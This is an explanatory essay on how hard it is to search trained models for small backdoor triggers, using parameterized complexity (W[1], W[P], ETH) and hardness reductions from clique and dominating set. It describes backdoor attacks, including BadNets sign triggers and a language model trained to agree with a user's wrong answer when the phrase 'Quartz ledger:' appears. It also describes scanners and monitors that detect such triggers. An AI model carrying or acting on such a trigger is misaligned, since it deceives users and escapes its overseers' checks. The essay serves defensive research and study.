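# Scanning models for small input triggers: how hard the search is and what testing can rule out

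## Triggers, backdoors and the cost of searching for small inputs

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour hidden in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the model's input contains a trigger. The trigger is a small change or addition to the input, such as a few coloured pixels in the corner of a photograph or a short phrase at the start of a prompt. On other inputs the model works about as well as one without a backdoor, so measuring its accuracy on ordinary data won't reveal the problem. People who download models from strangers, or pay outsiders to train them, would like to find such a trigger before an attacker uses it. How hard it is to find depends largely on its length k, the number of input positions (tokens, pixels or bits) that it sets.

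### A patch on a sign and a phrase in a prompt

Early examples came from image classifiers. *BadNets* (2017) trained traffic-sign detectors to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a small mark, such as a yellow square. The detectors mislabelled more than 90% of the marked stop signs, while their average accuracy on clean images stayed comparable to that of a normal detector. The detector also labelled a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a companion experiment in which a pattern of pixels in the bottom-right corner caused a handwritten 7 to be read as a 1, while accuracy on clean digits fell by only 0.17%. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*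 (2019) repeated the single-pixel version of the attack and found that it worked but was the slowest to train, at 80 passes over the data.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small open models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. If a user thinks the capital is Quito, the trained model still answers Lima, but it answers Quito when the phrase precedes the question. Such backdoors are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of source inputs (the ordinary inputs to which the trigger is added) on which the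 hidden behaviour appears. A working backdoor of this kind has a rate near 1.00, and a stealthy one leaves accuracy on clean prompts unchanged, at about 0.88.

The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens. Other triggers are longer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an open model whose training data contained a harmless nine-token Latin trigger that switches its output from English to French.

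A defender can scan a model for triggers before anyone relies on it, or flag them in incoming inputs at run time. When scanning, the tester has the model but no example of the trigger, and has to produce one or find some other sign of a backdoor. A run-time monitor doesn't have to search, because the attacker supplies the trigger, but by then the attack is under way. Khilar cites one method, *Watch the Weights*, that flagged between 56% and 100% of backdoor prompts, with false alarms on at most 1%. Such results don't show that a scanner could have found the same triggers beforehand, since the monitor only had to recognise them on arrival.

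Testers also differ in how much of the model they can see. With black-box access, a tester can only query the model, running it on one chosen input at a time, and see its outputs. With white-box access, the tester also sees the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the activations (the intermediate values the model computes for each input). Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models needs the model files, so it cannot examine a proprietary model that customers reach only through an interface. Khilar's method is also white-box, but it compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted original without running the suspect model. Its advantage is that testers do not have to guess inputs or run a model they distrust.

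### Counting the candidates

Suppose an input has n positions and each can take q values. For a black-and-white image of 1,000 pixels, n is 1,000 and q is 2. For a prompt, n is its length in tokens and q is the vocabulary size.

If the tester knows which k positions the trigger occupies, each can take q values, so there are q^k candidates. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines a trigger this way, as a choice of values from a finite alphabet for a fixed region of the image. If instead any k of the n positions in a given source input may change, the tester must first choose the positions, which can be done in C(n,k) = n!/(k!(n−k)!) ways. Each chosen position must then take one of the q−1 values it does not already have, so there are C(n,k)(q−1)^k candidates.

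A phrase that may appear anywhere in a prompt falls between these cases. Its tokens stay together, so the tester chooses one starting point instead of k separate positions. There are at most n starting points, so the count is at most about n·q^k.

| What the trigger sets | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k bytes in a fixed place (q = 256) | 256 | 65,536 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
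| k tokens in a fixed place (q = 49,152) | 49,152 | 2.4 × 10^9 | 5.8 × 10^18 | 8.2 × 10^46 |
| any k of 1,000 bits | 1,000 | 499,500 | 4.1 × 10^10 | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| any k of 784 grey pixels (q = 256) | 199,920 | 2.0 × 10^10 | 6.6 × 10^19 | 2.7 × 10^46 |

The searches in the left-hand column are easily feasible. *TokenScanner* (2026) tests every token in the vocabulary individually to find triggers in LoRAs, small add-on files of weights for image generators. At four tokens, the length of "Quartz ledger:", there are already 5.8 × 10^18 candidates, and each needs at least one query.

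But a large number of candidate triggers doesn't prove that the search is hard. Many problems have an astronomical number of candidate solutions and still have a fast algorithm, because the algorithm doesn't have to check most of them. A scanner could search quickly for triggers if such an algorithm exists when k is small.

### Small solutions that are easy to find, and small solutions that are not

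Parameterized complexity is the branch of computer science that deals with such questions. Ordinary complexity theory measures running time against the size of the input alone. Parameterized complexity also measures it against a second number, the parameter, which is often the size of the solution sought.

Three problems on graphs show why this is useful. A graph is a set of n points (vertices), with lines (edges) joining some pairs. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair is joined. A dominating set is a set of vertices such that every vertex outside it has a neighbour inside it. In each problem, the task is to decide whether the graph has such a set of k vertices, and the crude method is to try all C(n,k) sets. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets to try.

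There is a much better method for vertex cover. *Parameterized Algorithms* (Cygan, Fomin and colleagues, 2016) presents the problem as that of a doorman who must turn away at most k guests to prevent every possible fight. The algorithm picks any edge that the set does not yet cover. One of the edge's two ends has to go into the set, so the algorithm tries one and, if that fails, the other. Each choice uses up one of the k places, so the search branches at most k times in a row and ends in at most 2^k branches. The running time is about 2^k times the size of the graph. For 1,000 vertices and k = 10, 2^k·n is about 10^6 steps, or 10^7 counting the edges as well, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second.

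Nobody has found anything like this for clique or dominating set. An uncovered edge leaves two options, but a vertex that still needs a dominating neighbour may have hundreds. Downey and Thilikos (2011) write in *Confronting Intractability via Parameters* that the only known method for dominating set is to try all possibilities, which takes roughly n^k time.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·n^c, where n is (from here on) the size of the whole input, f is any computable function of k, and c is a constant that does not depend on k. Vertex cover is FPT, with f(k) = 2^k. The wider class XP allows f(k)·n^g(k), so the exponent of n can depend on k. Trying every set of k vertices has a running time of this form. The usual theory of NP-hardness does not distinguish between FPT and XP, because n^k is a polynomial for any fixed k, and the theory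 counts all polynomials as fast, even n^10.

The choice of parameter can change whether a problem is tractable. Clique looks intractable when the parameter is the size of the clique, but Cygan and colleagues point out that it is FPT when the parameter is Δ, the largest number of neighbours that any vertex has. An algorithm can try each vertex as a member of the clique and search for the rest among its neighbours, which takes about 2^Δ·Δ²·n steps. With 1,000 vertices and at most 20 neighbours each, that is about 4 × 10^11 steps, whatever the size of the clique. A hardness result for "small triggers" therefore applies only to testers who know nothing about the trigger except that it is small.

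### Circuits and the W-hierarchy

Theorists give evidence that a problem is not FPT by comparing it with a standard hard problem about circuits. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes n input bits and produces one output bit. The Hamming weight of an input is the number of ones in it. Weighted circuit satisfiability is the problem of deciding, given a circuit and a number k, whether some input of Hamming weight exactly k makes the circuit output 1.

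Trigger search closely resembles this problem. A neural network that computes with finite precision can be written as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, and a few extra gates can test whether its output shows the hidden behaviour. For a given source input made of bits, a one in position i of the circuit's input can mean "flip bit i of the source input". A circuit input of Hamming weight k then changes k bits, and the circuit outputs 1 when that change works as a trigger on that source input. A universal trigger, which must work whatever the rest of the input contains, fits this form less neatly, because checking even one candidate means considering every possible input around it.

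Some circuits are harder to satisfy than others, and the grading of hard problems depends on a circuit's weft. Weft is the largest number of large gates, meaning gates with more than two inputs, on any path from an input to the output. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates of any size on such a path.

Independent set, the problem of finding k vertices no two of which are joined, needs a circuit of weft 1. The circuit has one input bit per vertex. For each edge, a small OR gate checks that at least one end is not in the set, and a single large AND gate combines the results. Clique works the same way, with a small check for each pair of vertices that lacks an edge. Dominating set needs weft 2 because a path runs through two large gates. For each vertex, a large OR gate checks that the vertex or one of its neighbours is in the set, and a large AND gate combines the results.

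The class W[t] contains every problem that can be translated into weighted circuit satisfiability for circuits of weft at most t and some constant depth. The translation must run in FPT time, and the new parameter must depend only on the old one. This last condition rules out the usual translation from independent set to vertex cover. A graph with n vertices has an independent set of size k exactly when it has a vertex cover of size n−k, so the new parameter depends on n as well as k. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, the cover has 990 vertices, and the fast vertex-cover algorithm would need an infeasible 2^990 steps.

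Clique and independent set are complete for W[1], meaning they are as hard as anything in the class, and dominating set is complete for W[2]. W[P] is at the top of the hierarchy and allows any circuit, with no limits on weft or depth. Modern networks have many layers that each sum many terms, so W[P] is the natural first class to try for the search for a k-bit trigger on one source input. Membership in W[P] shows only that the search is no harder than the hardest problems in that class. Showing that it is equally hard would require a proof about networks.

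The classes are ordered FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ W[P] ⊆ XP. Theorists have proved that FPT is strictly smaller than XP, but not which of the inclusions between them are strict, so every hardness result here rests on the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. Downey and Thilikos defend this assumption with an argument about nondeterministic machines that may have up to n options at each step. Deciding whether such a machine can accept within k steps is complete for W[1], and there seems to be no general method except following roughly n^k paths.

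Another argument for FPT ≠ W[1] has recently failed. It relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recounts how algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which appeared in October 2026, refuted the hypothesis. FPT ≠ W[1] does not imply the hypothesis, so it could still be true, though it has less support than it had a year ago. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, still treats it as the field's standard assumption, comparable to P ≠ NP. Older textbook bounds that cite the Exponential Time Hypothesis need either a proof from a different assumption or a weaker statement.

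### Guessing k log n bits

A second description of W[P] is closer to searching for a trigger phrase. In weighted circuit satisfiability, k of the n input bits are ones, so an input can be described by listing the positions of those ones. Each position takes about log₂ n bits, so the list takes about k·log₂ n bits. A small decoding circuit, placed in front of the original one, turns the list back into n bits. Downey and Thilikos give this as the proof that a problem without a weight condition is also complete for W[P]. The problem is to decide whether a circuit with at most n gates and only k log n inputs outputs 1 for some setting of those inputs.

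Each token in a trigger is one choice from a vocabulary of n, so it holds log₂ n bits of information, and a trigger of k tokens holds k log₂ n bits. With a vocabulary of 49,152, each token holds about 15.6 bits, so the four-token trigger "Quartz ledger:" holds about 62 bits. Searching for it blindly is like guessing a 62-bit key, but a white-box tester can also inspect the model's internals.

### What counts as one position

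Whether a trigger search is FPT depends on how the trigger is described. A trigger of k bytes in a fixed place has 256^k candidates, and testing each one takes one run of the model. Brute force therefore takes 256^k times a polynomial in the size of the model, which is FPT. The search is still infeasible at k = 10, where there are 1.2 × 10^24 candidates, nearly five times the number of ten-vertex sets in the clique example. At a billion runs per second, testing them all would take about 38 million years. FPT restricts how the running time grows with n, but it allows f(k) to be arbitrarily large.

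The number of possible triggers grows as n^k only if something the tester has to choose from grows with the input. The vocabulary may do so. Its size is constant for a single model, so q^k depends only on k, but it varies across models. Khilar tested one model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and another with 151,665. The second vocabulary is about 3.09 times as large, so it has about 3.09^4, or 91, times as many four-token triggers. The number of positions to choose from may also grow. When any k bits of the input can change, there are C(n,k) possible changes, roughly n^k/k!, even though each bit has only one other value.

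The size of the search also depends on the unit. "Quartz ledger:" has four tokens but fourteen characters, so a search over bytes has 256^14, or about 5 × 10^33, candidates, while a search over tokens has 5.8 × 10^18. The token search is smaller because most short strings of letters are not tokens. Hamming weight also depends on the encoding. If the encoding gives each position one bit for every token in the vocabulary and sets only the bit for the token at that position, four tokens contribute four ones, so the weight equals the trigger length. If it writes each token's number in binary, the same four tokens can contribute anything from 0 to 60 ones.

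## Finding one small change that flips a model's output

The simplest version of trigger search is to decide, given a network, an input x and a number k, whether changing at most k positions of x can change the network's output. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call this problem Minimum Change Required. They wanted to explain automated decisions. For example, someone whose application was rejected by a system may want to know the smallest revision that would get it accepted.

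In their version the input is a string of n bits and the model outputs 0 or 1. The answer is yes if some input y differs from x in at most k bits and gets the other output. A yes doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor, because ordinary classifiers also have small changes that flip them. A no rules out every trigger of up to k bits, but only on that one source input. (Triggers that must work on every input pose a harder problem, which *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* places one level higher in the usual hierarchy of complexity classes.)

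The tester can find a small change that flips the output using an algorithm that only decides whether one exists. The tester goes through the positions one at a time, freezing each at its original value and rerunning the algorithm. If the result is still yes, the position stays frozen. Otherwise, the tester releases it. After n runs, at most k positions remain free, and flipping all of them changes the output.

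Barceló and colleagues proved that Minimum Change Required is NP-complete for neural networks. They turn a graph into a network that outputs 1 when the chosen vertices form a vertex cover. This doesn't show that the problem is hard when k, the number of changes allowed, is small, because vertex cover is fixed-parameter tractable. A proof that small changes are hard to find has to start from a problem that is hard for small k, such as clique.

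### A network that recognises cliques

Take a graph with n vertices and give the network one input bit per vertex, where x_i = 1 means that vertex i belongs to the chosen set. Two standard functions do the work. The ReLU function, relu(z), equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and step(z) equals 1 when z is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The network computes

f(x) = step( Σ x_i − k − Σ relu(x_i + x_j − 1) ),

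where the second sum runs over all pairs of vertices i and j that no edge joins. For such a pair, relu(x_i + x_j − 1) is 1 if the set contains both vertices and 0 otherwise. The total inside the step function is therefore the number of chosen vertices, minus k, minus the number of missing edges among them.

When the source input is all zeros, the total is −k and the output is 0. Changing at most k bits to 1 chooses at most k vertices, so the number of chosen vertices minus k is at most 0, and missing edges can only lower the total. The total reaches 0, which flips the output, only if the chosen set has exactly k vertices and no missing edges, making it a k-clique. So the network has a flip of at most k bits exactly when the graph has a k-clique.

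For example, take five vertices with edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, and let k = 3. The only triangle is {1, 2, 3}. The five pairs without an edge are 1–4, 1–5, 2–4, 2–5 and 3–5.

| Bits set to 1 | Number set, minus 3 | Missing edges | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3, 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
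| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Of the 32 possible inputs, only the triangle produces a 1. Seeing the total before the step function helps a tester only a little, because the total is −1 for both {1, 2} and {3, 4}, even though adding a third vertex can complete the triangle only from {1, 2}.

The network needs only one hidden layer, with one neuron for each missing edge to compute the penalty and one for each vertex to pass its bit through unchanged. The example needs ten hidden neurons, and a graph with 1,000 vertices and half the possible edges needs about 250,000, which is small by current standards. The weights are all 1, −1 or 0.

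Building the network takes polynomial time and leaves k unchanged, so this is a valid parameterized reduction, and Minimum Change Required is W[1]-hard with parameter k. If an algorithm could find small changes that flip the output in time f(k)·n^c for every network with one hidden layer, it could also find cliques that fast, and FPT would equal W[1]. This result applies to the worst case, and trained networks may be easier.

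### Models for which the search is easy

The search is easy without the hidden layer. A perceptron computes a score, which is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant (the bias), and applies the step function to it. Flipping a given bit changes the score by a fixed amount, regardless of the other bits. The best strategy is to sort the bits by how far each flip moves the score towards the other output, flip the top k (leaving out any that move it the wrong way) and run the model once to check whether the output changes.

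Suppose the weights are 3, −5 and −2, the bias is 5 and the input is 1, 0, 1. The score is 6, so the output is 1. Flipping the second bit lowers the score by 5, flipping the first lowers it by 3, and flipping the third raises it by 2. The best single flip only lowers the score to 1, but flipping the first two bits lowers it to −2, so the smallest change that flips the output is two bits. Barceló and colleagues showed that this method takes linear time.

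Sorting fails on the clique network because the effect of flipping one bit depends on which other bits are set. In the example, setting bit 4 raises the total by 1 if every other bit is 0, but lowers it by 1 if bits 1 and 2 are set, because it then brings in two missing edges.

The smallest change is also easy to find for free binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a flowchart in which each box tests one bit, no path tests the same bit twice, and every path ends in an output of 0 or 1. Decision trees are a special case. The algorithm works backwards from the ends and labels each box with the smallest number of flips needed to get from there to the other output. Ends with the other output are labelled 0, and ends with the original output are labelled infinity. At each box, following the branch that matches x takes no flips and following the opposite branch takes one. The box's label is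 therefore the smaller of the matching branch's label and the opposite branch's label plus one. The label on the starting box is the smallest number of flips that changes the model's output, and the algorithm finds it in one pass over the diagram.

The search needs the rule against repeated questions. Without it, the path requiring the smallest input change might need a bit to be 0 at one box and 1 at a later one, so no input could follow it.

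A scanner might try to convert a neural network into a diagram and run this algorithm. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time conversion can work for every network, because converting the network and then running the algorithm would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Some networks may convert well, and for those the search would be fast.

### Lists of rules and forests of trees

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2024) studied how hard it is to explain the decisions of models built from readable rules, which sit between perceptrons and deep networks. The size of the explanation is one of the parameters. One of the problems it studied is finding a small contrastive explanation, a set of features that can change the decision when only those features are changed. For models with binary features, this is the same problem as Minimum Change Required.

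Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) gave a general upper bound in an expanded version of *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*. If a model with n features runs in polynomial time, a tester can try flipping each set of at most k features, which takes roughly n^k runs and puts the problem in XP. Each set needs only one run, because every feature in a smallest explanation has to flip. The bound also applies to neural networks.

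Some models, such as decision lists, allow a faster search. A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules, and the first rule that applies decides the output. To flip the output, the algorithm picks a rule with the other output and changes the features needed to satisfy it. If an earlier rule still applies, the algorithm changes a feature so that one of that rule's conditions fails. If each rule has at most *a* conditions, there are at most *a* ways to do this, and each uses one of the *k* allowed changes. The search therefore has at most *a^k* branches for each target rule, much like the *2^k* branches of the vertex-cover algorithm. With three conditions per rule and *k* = 10, that is 59,049 branches.

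This method fails if the rules can be long. Ordyniak and colleagues proved that the problem is then W[2]-hard for decision lists and for decision sets, which are unordered collections of rules. Their proof uses hitting set, the problem of choosing k elements that include at least one member of every set in a given family. Dominating set is a special case, in which each vertex and its neighbours form one of the sets.

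The dominating-set case shows how the proof works. The model has one feature and one rule for each vertex of a graph, and each rule outputs 1 if its vertex and all that vertex's neighbours are on. In the starting input every feature is on, so every rule applies. To get an output of 0, the tester has to break every rule by switching off, for each vertex, that vertex or at least one of its neighbours. The features switched off must therefore form a dominating set.

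A neural network with one hidden layer can encode the same rules. For each rule with m conditions, a hidden neuron computes relu(sum of its m bits − m + 1), which is 1 if all m bits are on and 0 otherwise. The output neuron applies the step function to the sum of the hidden neurons' outputs minus 1, so it outputs 1 if any rule applies. Minimum Change Required is therefore W[2]-hard, not just W[1]-hard, for networks with one hidden layer.

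Ordyniak and colleagues also looked at forests, in which many decision trees vote and the majority wins. Finding a small change that flips the output is easy for a single tree, as above, but W[1]-hard for a forest, even if every tree has constant size. The clique network has the same structure, since each of its hidden neurons depends on only one or two bits. Inspecting the parts of a model separately won't solve the problem if the trigger depends on their sum.

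### Deep networks and W[P]

If the network can have any number of layers, Minimum Change Required is W[P]-complete. Proving this requires showing that the problem is W[P]-hard and that it is in W[P].

The first relies on a construction by Barceló and colleagues that turns any Boolean circuit into a ReLU network in polynomial time. A NOT gate becomes relu(1 − x). An AND gate with m inputs becomes relu(x_1 + … + x_m − (m − 1)), which is 1 only if all m inputs are 1. An OR gate can be built from AND and NOT gates. Where a wire skips a layer, extra neurons copy its value forward. A final neuron applies the step function.

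Weighted circuit satisfiability requires exactly k ones, while Minimum Change Required, starting from all zeros, allows any number up to k. Szeider's *Backdoor Sets for DLL Subsolvers* describes a way around this remaining mismatch. (The "backdoors" in the title are sets of variables that help a program solve logical formulas, not hidden behaviour.) The satisfiability problem remains W[P]-hard for monotone circuits, which have no NOT gates. Turning on more inputs of a monotone circuit can never turn its output off, so a circuit with at least k inputs that accepts an input with fewer than k ones also accepts one with exactly k. If we convert such a circuit into a network and start from the all-zero input, on which it outputs 0, then changing at most k bits can flip the output exactly when the circuit accepts an input with k ones.

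Membership follows from the k log n bits described earlier, which encode a list of k positions. A circuit can read the list, flip those bits of x, run the network and compare the new output with the old one. The circuit has polynomial size because running the network takes polynomial time.

An FPT algorithm for finding small flips in networks of any depth would therefore give an FPT algorithm for every problem in the W-hierarchy. This is stronger evidence that the problem is hard than the clique network provides, but it requires networks whose depth can grow with the circuit.

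### Networks with a fixed number of layers

An actual network has a fixed number of layers, and W[P]-hardness doesn't show how the difficulty depends on that number. Barceló and colleagues studied this dependence using a version of the W-hierarchy built from majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and a circuit may connect the same input to it several times. It resembles a neuron more closely than an AND or OR gate does, since a neuron also adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The class W(Maj)[t] is defined like W[t], with weft at most t, but its circuits contain only majority gates.

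They prove that, for every t ≥ 1, Minimum Change Required on networks with 3t+3 layers (counting the output layer) is W(Maj)[t]-hard and belongs to W(Maj)[3t+7].

The hardness proof simulates majority gates with neurons. If m inputs feed a gate and s of them are 1, the gate's output equals relu(s − ⌊m/2⌋) − relu(s − ⌊m/2⌋ − 1). With five inputs, s = 2 gives 0 − 0 = 0, s = 3 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and s = 5 gives 3 − 2 = 1.

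The number 3t+3 comes from flattening the circuit first. A path through a circuit of weft t passes through at most t large gates, with at most t+1 clusters of small gates before, between and after them. Each cluster has a bounded number of inputs, so two layers of gates can replace it. The flattened circuit has t layers for the large gates, 2(t+1) for the clusters and one for a new output gate, for a total of 3t+3.

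The proof of the upper bound translates in the other direction, from neurons to gates, and the precision of the weights matters here. Because a ReLU neuron can output large numbers and a gate outputs only 0 or 1, the proof scales all weights to whole numbers and replaces each ReLU neuron with S step neurons, where S is at least as large as any value the neuron can take. The first step neuron outputs 1 if the value is at least 1, the second if it is at least 2, and so on, so their sum equals the ReLU output. For example, if S is 3, a value of 2 turns on two of the three step neurons.

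This works only if S isn't too large. The theorem therefore requires every weight and bias to have at most O(log N) decimal digits, where N is the number of neurons. For a fixed number of layers, S is then polynomial in N. With longer weights, S could be exponential and the translation would take too long. The finished circuit has four more layers than the network. One applies the flips to x, one is a new output layer, and two turn the threshold gates into the kind of majority circuit the class allows.

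The gap between the two bounds is wide. With t = 1, the problem for six-layer networks is in W(Maj)[10]. With t = 11, the problem for 36-layer networks is W(Maj)[11]-hard. If the levels of the majority hierarchy are all different, small flips are harder to find in 36-layer networks than in six-layer ones. The theorem doesn't show whether twelve layers are harder than six. Shallow networks can also be hard to scan. The clique and dominating-set networks are already hard with two layers, one hidden and one for the output.

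### Settling for a larger change

A tester may not need the smallest change. If a three-bit trigger exists, a scanner that returns a thirty-bit one would still alert the tester. Theorists study whether a fast algorithm can always find a change whose size is within some factor of the smallest.

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) describes an early result by Weng and colleagues on finding the closest input that changes a model's output. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a distance within a factor of about ln n of the smallest, where n is the number of neurons. For a million neurons, that factor is about 14.

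Artelt and colleagues proved a bound that looks far stronger but applies to a different objective. Their objective is the squared error between the network's output and the desired output plus a weighted penalty for the change, rather than the number of flipped bits. For any polynomial p, no polynomial-time algorithm can come within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best answer unless P = NP, even for networks with one hidden layer and binary inputs.

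The proof depends on the error term. It converts a logical formula into a network that outputs 0, the desired value, if the input encodes a solution, and at least a huge number M if it doesn't. Any input that misses the desired output then has an objective value of at least M², which is more than 2^p(n) times that of any solution. An algorithm with the guarantee would therefore have to find a solution whenever one exists.

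So the hard part is finding any input that gives the desired output. On a 1,000-bit input, a change that flips the output alters between 1 and 1,000 bits, so any such change is at most 1,000 times as large as the smallest one. An approximation factor above 1,000 therefore puts no further limit on the number of bits changed.

The clique network leads to a similar conclusion for small k. If it outputs 1 on a set of vertices of any size, that set has at least k vertices plus one for each missing edge. Removing one end of each missing edge leaves at least k vertices that are all joined to each other, so the graph has a k-clique. If the graph has no k-clique, the network therefore outputs 0 on every input. An algorithm would still solve clique even if it could only distinguish networks with a k-bit flip from networks with no flip of any size. Accepting longer triggers therefore does not make the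 search fixed-parameter tractable in the worst case.

### Real-valued inputs and transformers

All these results assume that each position has a finite number of values. If that number is fixed, brute force over k known positions is FPT. With real-valued inputs, there is no finite list to try. Fixing the rest of the input leaves a network with k real inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that verifying basic properties of such networks, such as whether the output is ever positive, is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer. Knowing the trigger's positions therefore may not be enough to make the search FPT. It isn't known whether the problem with one hidden layer is also W[2]-hard, as it is for k changes to a string of bits.

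Language models raise a different difficulty because most are transformers, which represent each token as a vector of numbers. Attention layers mix information between positions by taking weighted averages of these vectors, and feed-forward layers then apply a small neural network at each position separately.

The upper bounds carry over. For prompts of length n and a vocabulary of q tokens, trying every change of up to k tokens takes about (nq)^k model runs. Specifying k positions and their new tokens takes about k·log₂(nq) bits, so for a transformer with finite precision the problem is again in W[P].

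The clique network can also be built as a simplified transformer, if the vectors can be as wide as the prompt is long. The prompt uses two tokens, 0 and 1. A 1 at position i is represented by a vector with a single 1 in coordinate i, and a 0 by the zero vector. An attention layer that weighs all positions equally then outputs the bit string divided by n, the prompt length. A feed-forward layer can multiply by n and compute f as before. Finding k token changes that flip the output is therefore W[1]-hard for these simplified transformers.

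Real transformers differ from this construction in ways that could matter. Their width is fixed when they are built, while the prompt can grow much longer. They also have normalisation steps, which the construction leaves out. No theorem seems to settle whether finding k token changes that flip the output is W[1]-hard for transformers of fixed width.

The closest published results concern a broader question. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given transformer encoder, which reads a text and classifies it, accepts at least one input. For one class of encoders that theorists often study, no algorithm can decide this for inputs of unlimited length. With fixed-width arithmetic, such as the low-bit numbers that many deployed models use, an algorithm can decide it, but this can take exponential time or more. If the tester also limits the input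 length, the problem is NP-complete, provided the running time may grow with the limit itself. The paper does not use the number of changed tokens as a parameter, so its NP-completeness result leaves the same gap for short triggers as the vertex-cover proof did for ordinary networks.

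## How much an algorithm can save over trying every candidate

Unless FPT = W[1], k has to stay in the exponent of n. But W[1]-hardness doesn't show how large the exponent must be, so it doesn't rule out a running time of n^√k. For a 16-bit trigger in a 1,000-bit input, that would be a feasible n^4 = 10^12 steps, while trying every set of 16 bits takes about 4 × 10^34 runs. Ruling out such savings requires stronger assumptions than FPT ≠ W[1], and the two best-known ones failed in October 2026.

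### The exponential time hypothesis and clique

Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of N true-or-false variables satisfies every clause of a formula, where a clause joins up to three variables or their negations by OR. Trying every setting takes 2^N steps. ETH states that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(cN) steps. If it is true, faster algorithms than trying every setting could exist, but they would still take exponential time.

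*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists several consequences that made the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) worth studying. One is that no algorithm can find a clique of size k in f(k)·n^o(k) time, where o(k) is any function that grows more slowly than k, such as √k or k/log k. This would still allow an exponent of k/10.

The proof turns a large graph-colouring problem into a search for a k-clique. Under ETH, deciding whether the N points of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that joined points differ takes exponential time. The proof divides the points into k groups and builds a new graph with one vertex for each valid colouring of each group, so each group has at most 3^(N/k) vertices. Two vertices are joined if they come from different groups and their colourings don't clash. A k-clique then gives a colouring of the whole original graph. The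 new graph has n ≤ k·3^(N/k) vertices, so an n^√k algorithm for clique would solve the colouring problem in roughly 3^(N/√k) steps. For any c > 0, this is below 2^(cN) when k is large enough, which contradicts ETH.

The bound also applies to trigger search because the clique network has one input bit per vertex and represents a k-clique with k flips. An algorithm that found triggers of k flips in f(k)·n^o(k) time would therefore find k-cliques equally fast. If the network had needed k² flips to represent a k-clique, the same argument would have ruled out only exponents that grow more slowly than the square root of the number of flips.

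### What is left without ETH

The algorithms that refuted ETH work for any fixed limit on clause length and, as Brunner and colleagues report, run in 2^O(N log log N/√log N) time. Cook (2026) reported a simpler proof a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The exponent in the running time grows only slightly more slowly than N, so the saving has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

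The refutation doesn't give a fast algorithm for clique either. The colouring argument turns fast clique algorithms into fast 3-SAT algorithms, and nothing here does the reverse. The n^o(k) bound may still be true, but proving it requires a different assumption.

Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990, which they prove equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(N^(1−ε)) time for any ε > 0. The new algorithms are not that fast. If SH holds, dividing the N points into √N groups shows that no algorithm can solve clique in 2^O(k)·n^(k^c) time for any constant c < 1. SH therefore rules out an exponent of √k, but not one of k/log k. Brunner and colleagues also list weaker assumptions to use if SH fails.

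Another assumption, Szeider's k × k Clique Hypothesis, implies the full n^o(k) bound for clique, and so for trigger search. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) describes the hypothesis, which concerns graphs whose vertices form a k-by-k grid. The task is to find a clique with one vertex from each row. There are k^k = 2^(k log k) ways to choose the vertices, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm solves the task in 2^o(k log k) time. However, this is itself an assumption about clique, and it dates from October 2026, so researchers have had little time to try to disprove it.

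Whether FPT ≠ W[1] is still an open question, but the refutation did settle a question about M[1], a class between the two. M[1] includes the problem of deciding whether a 3-SAT formula with only about k log n variables can be satisfied, where n is the length of the whole input. Molter explains that FPT ≠ M[1] is equivalent to a version of ETH that the new algorithms also refute, so M[1] = FPT.

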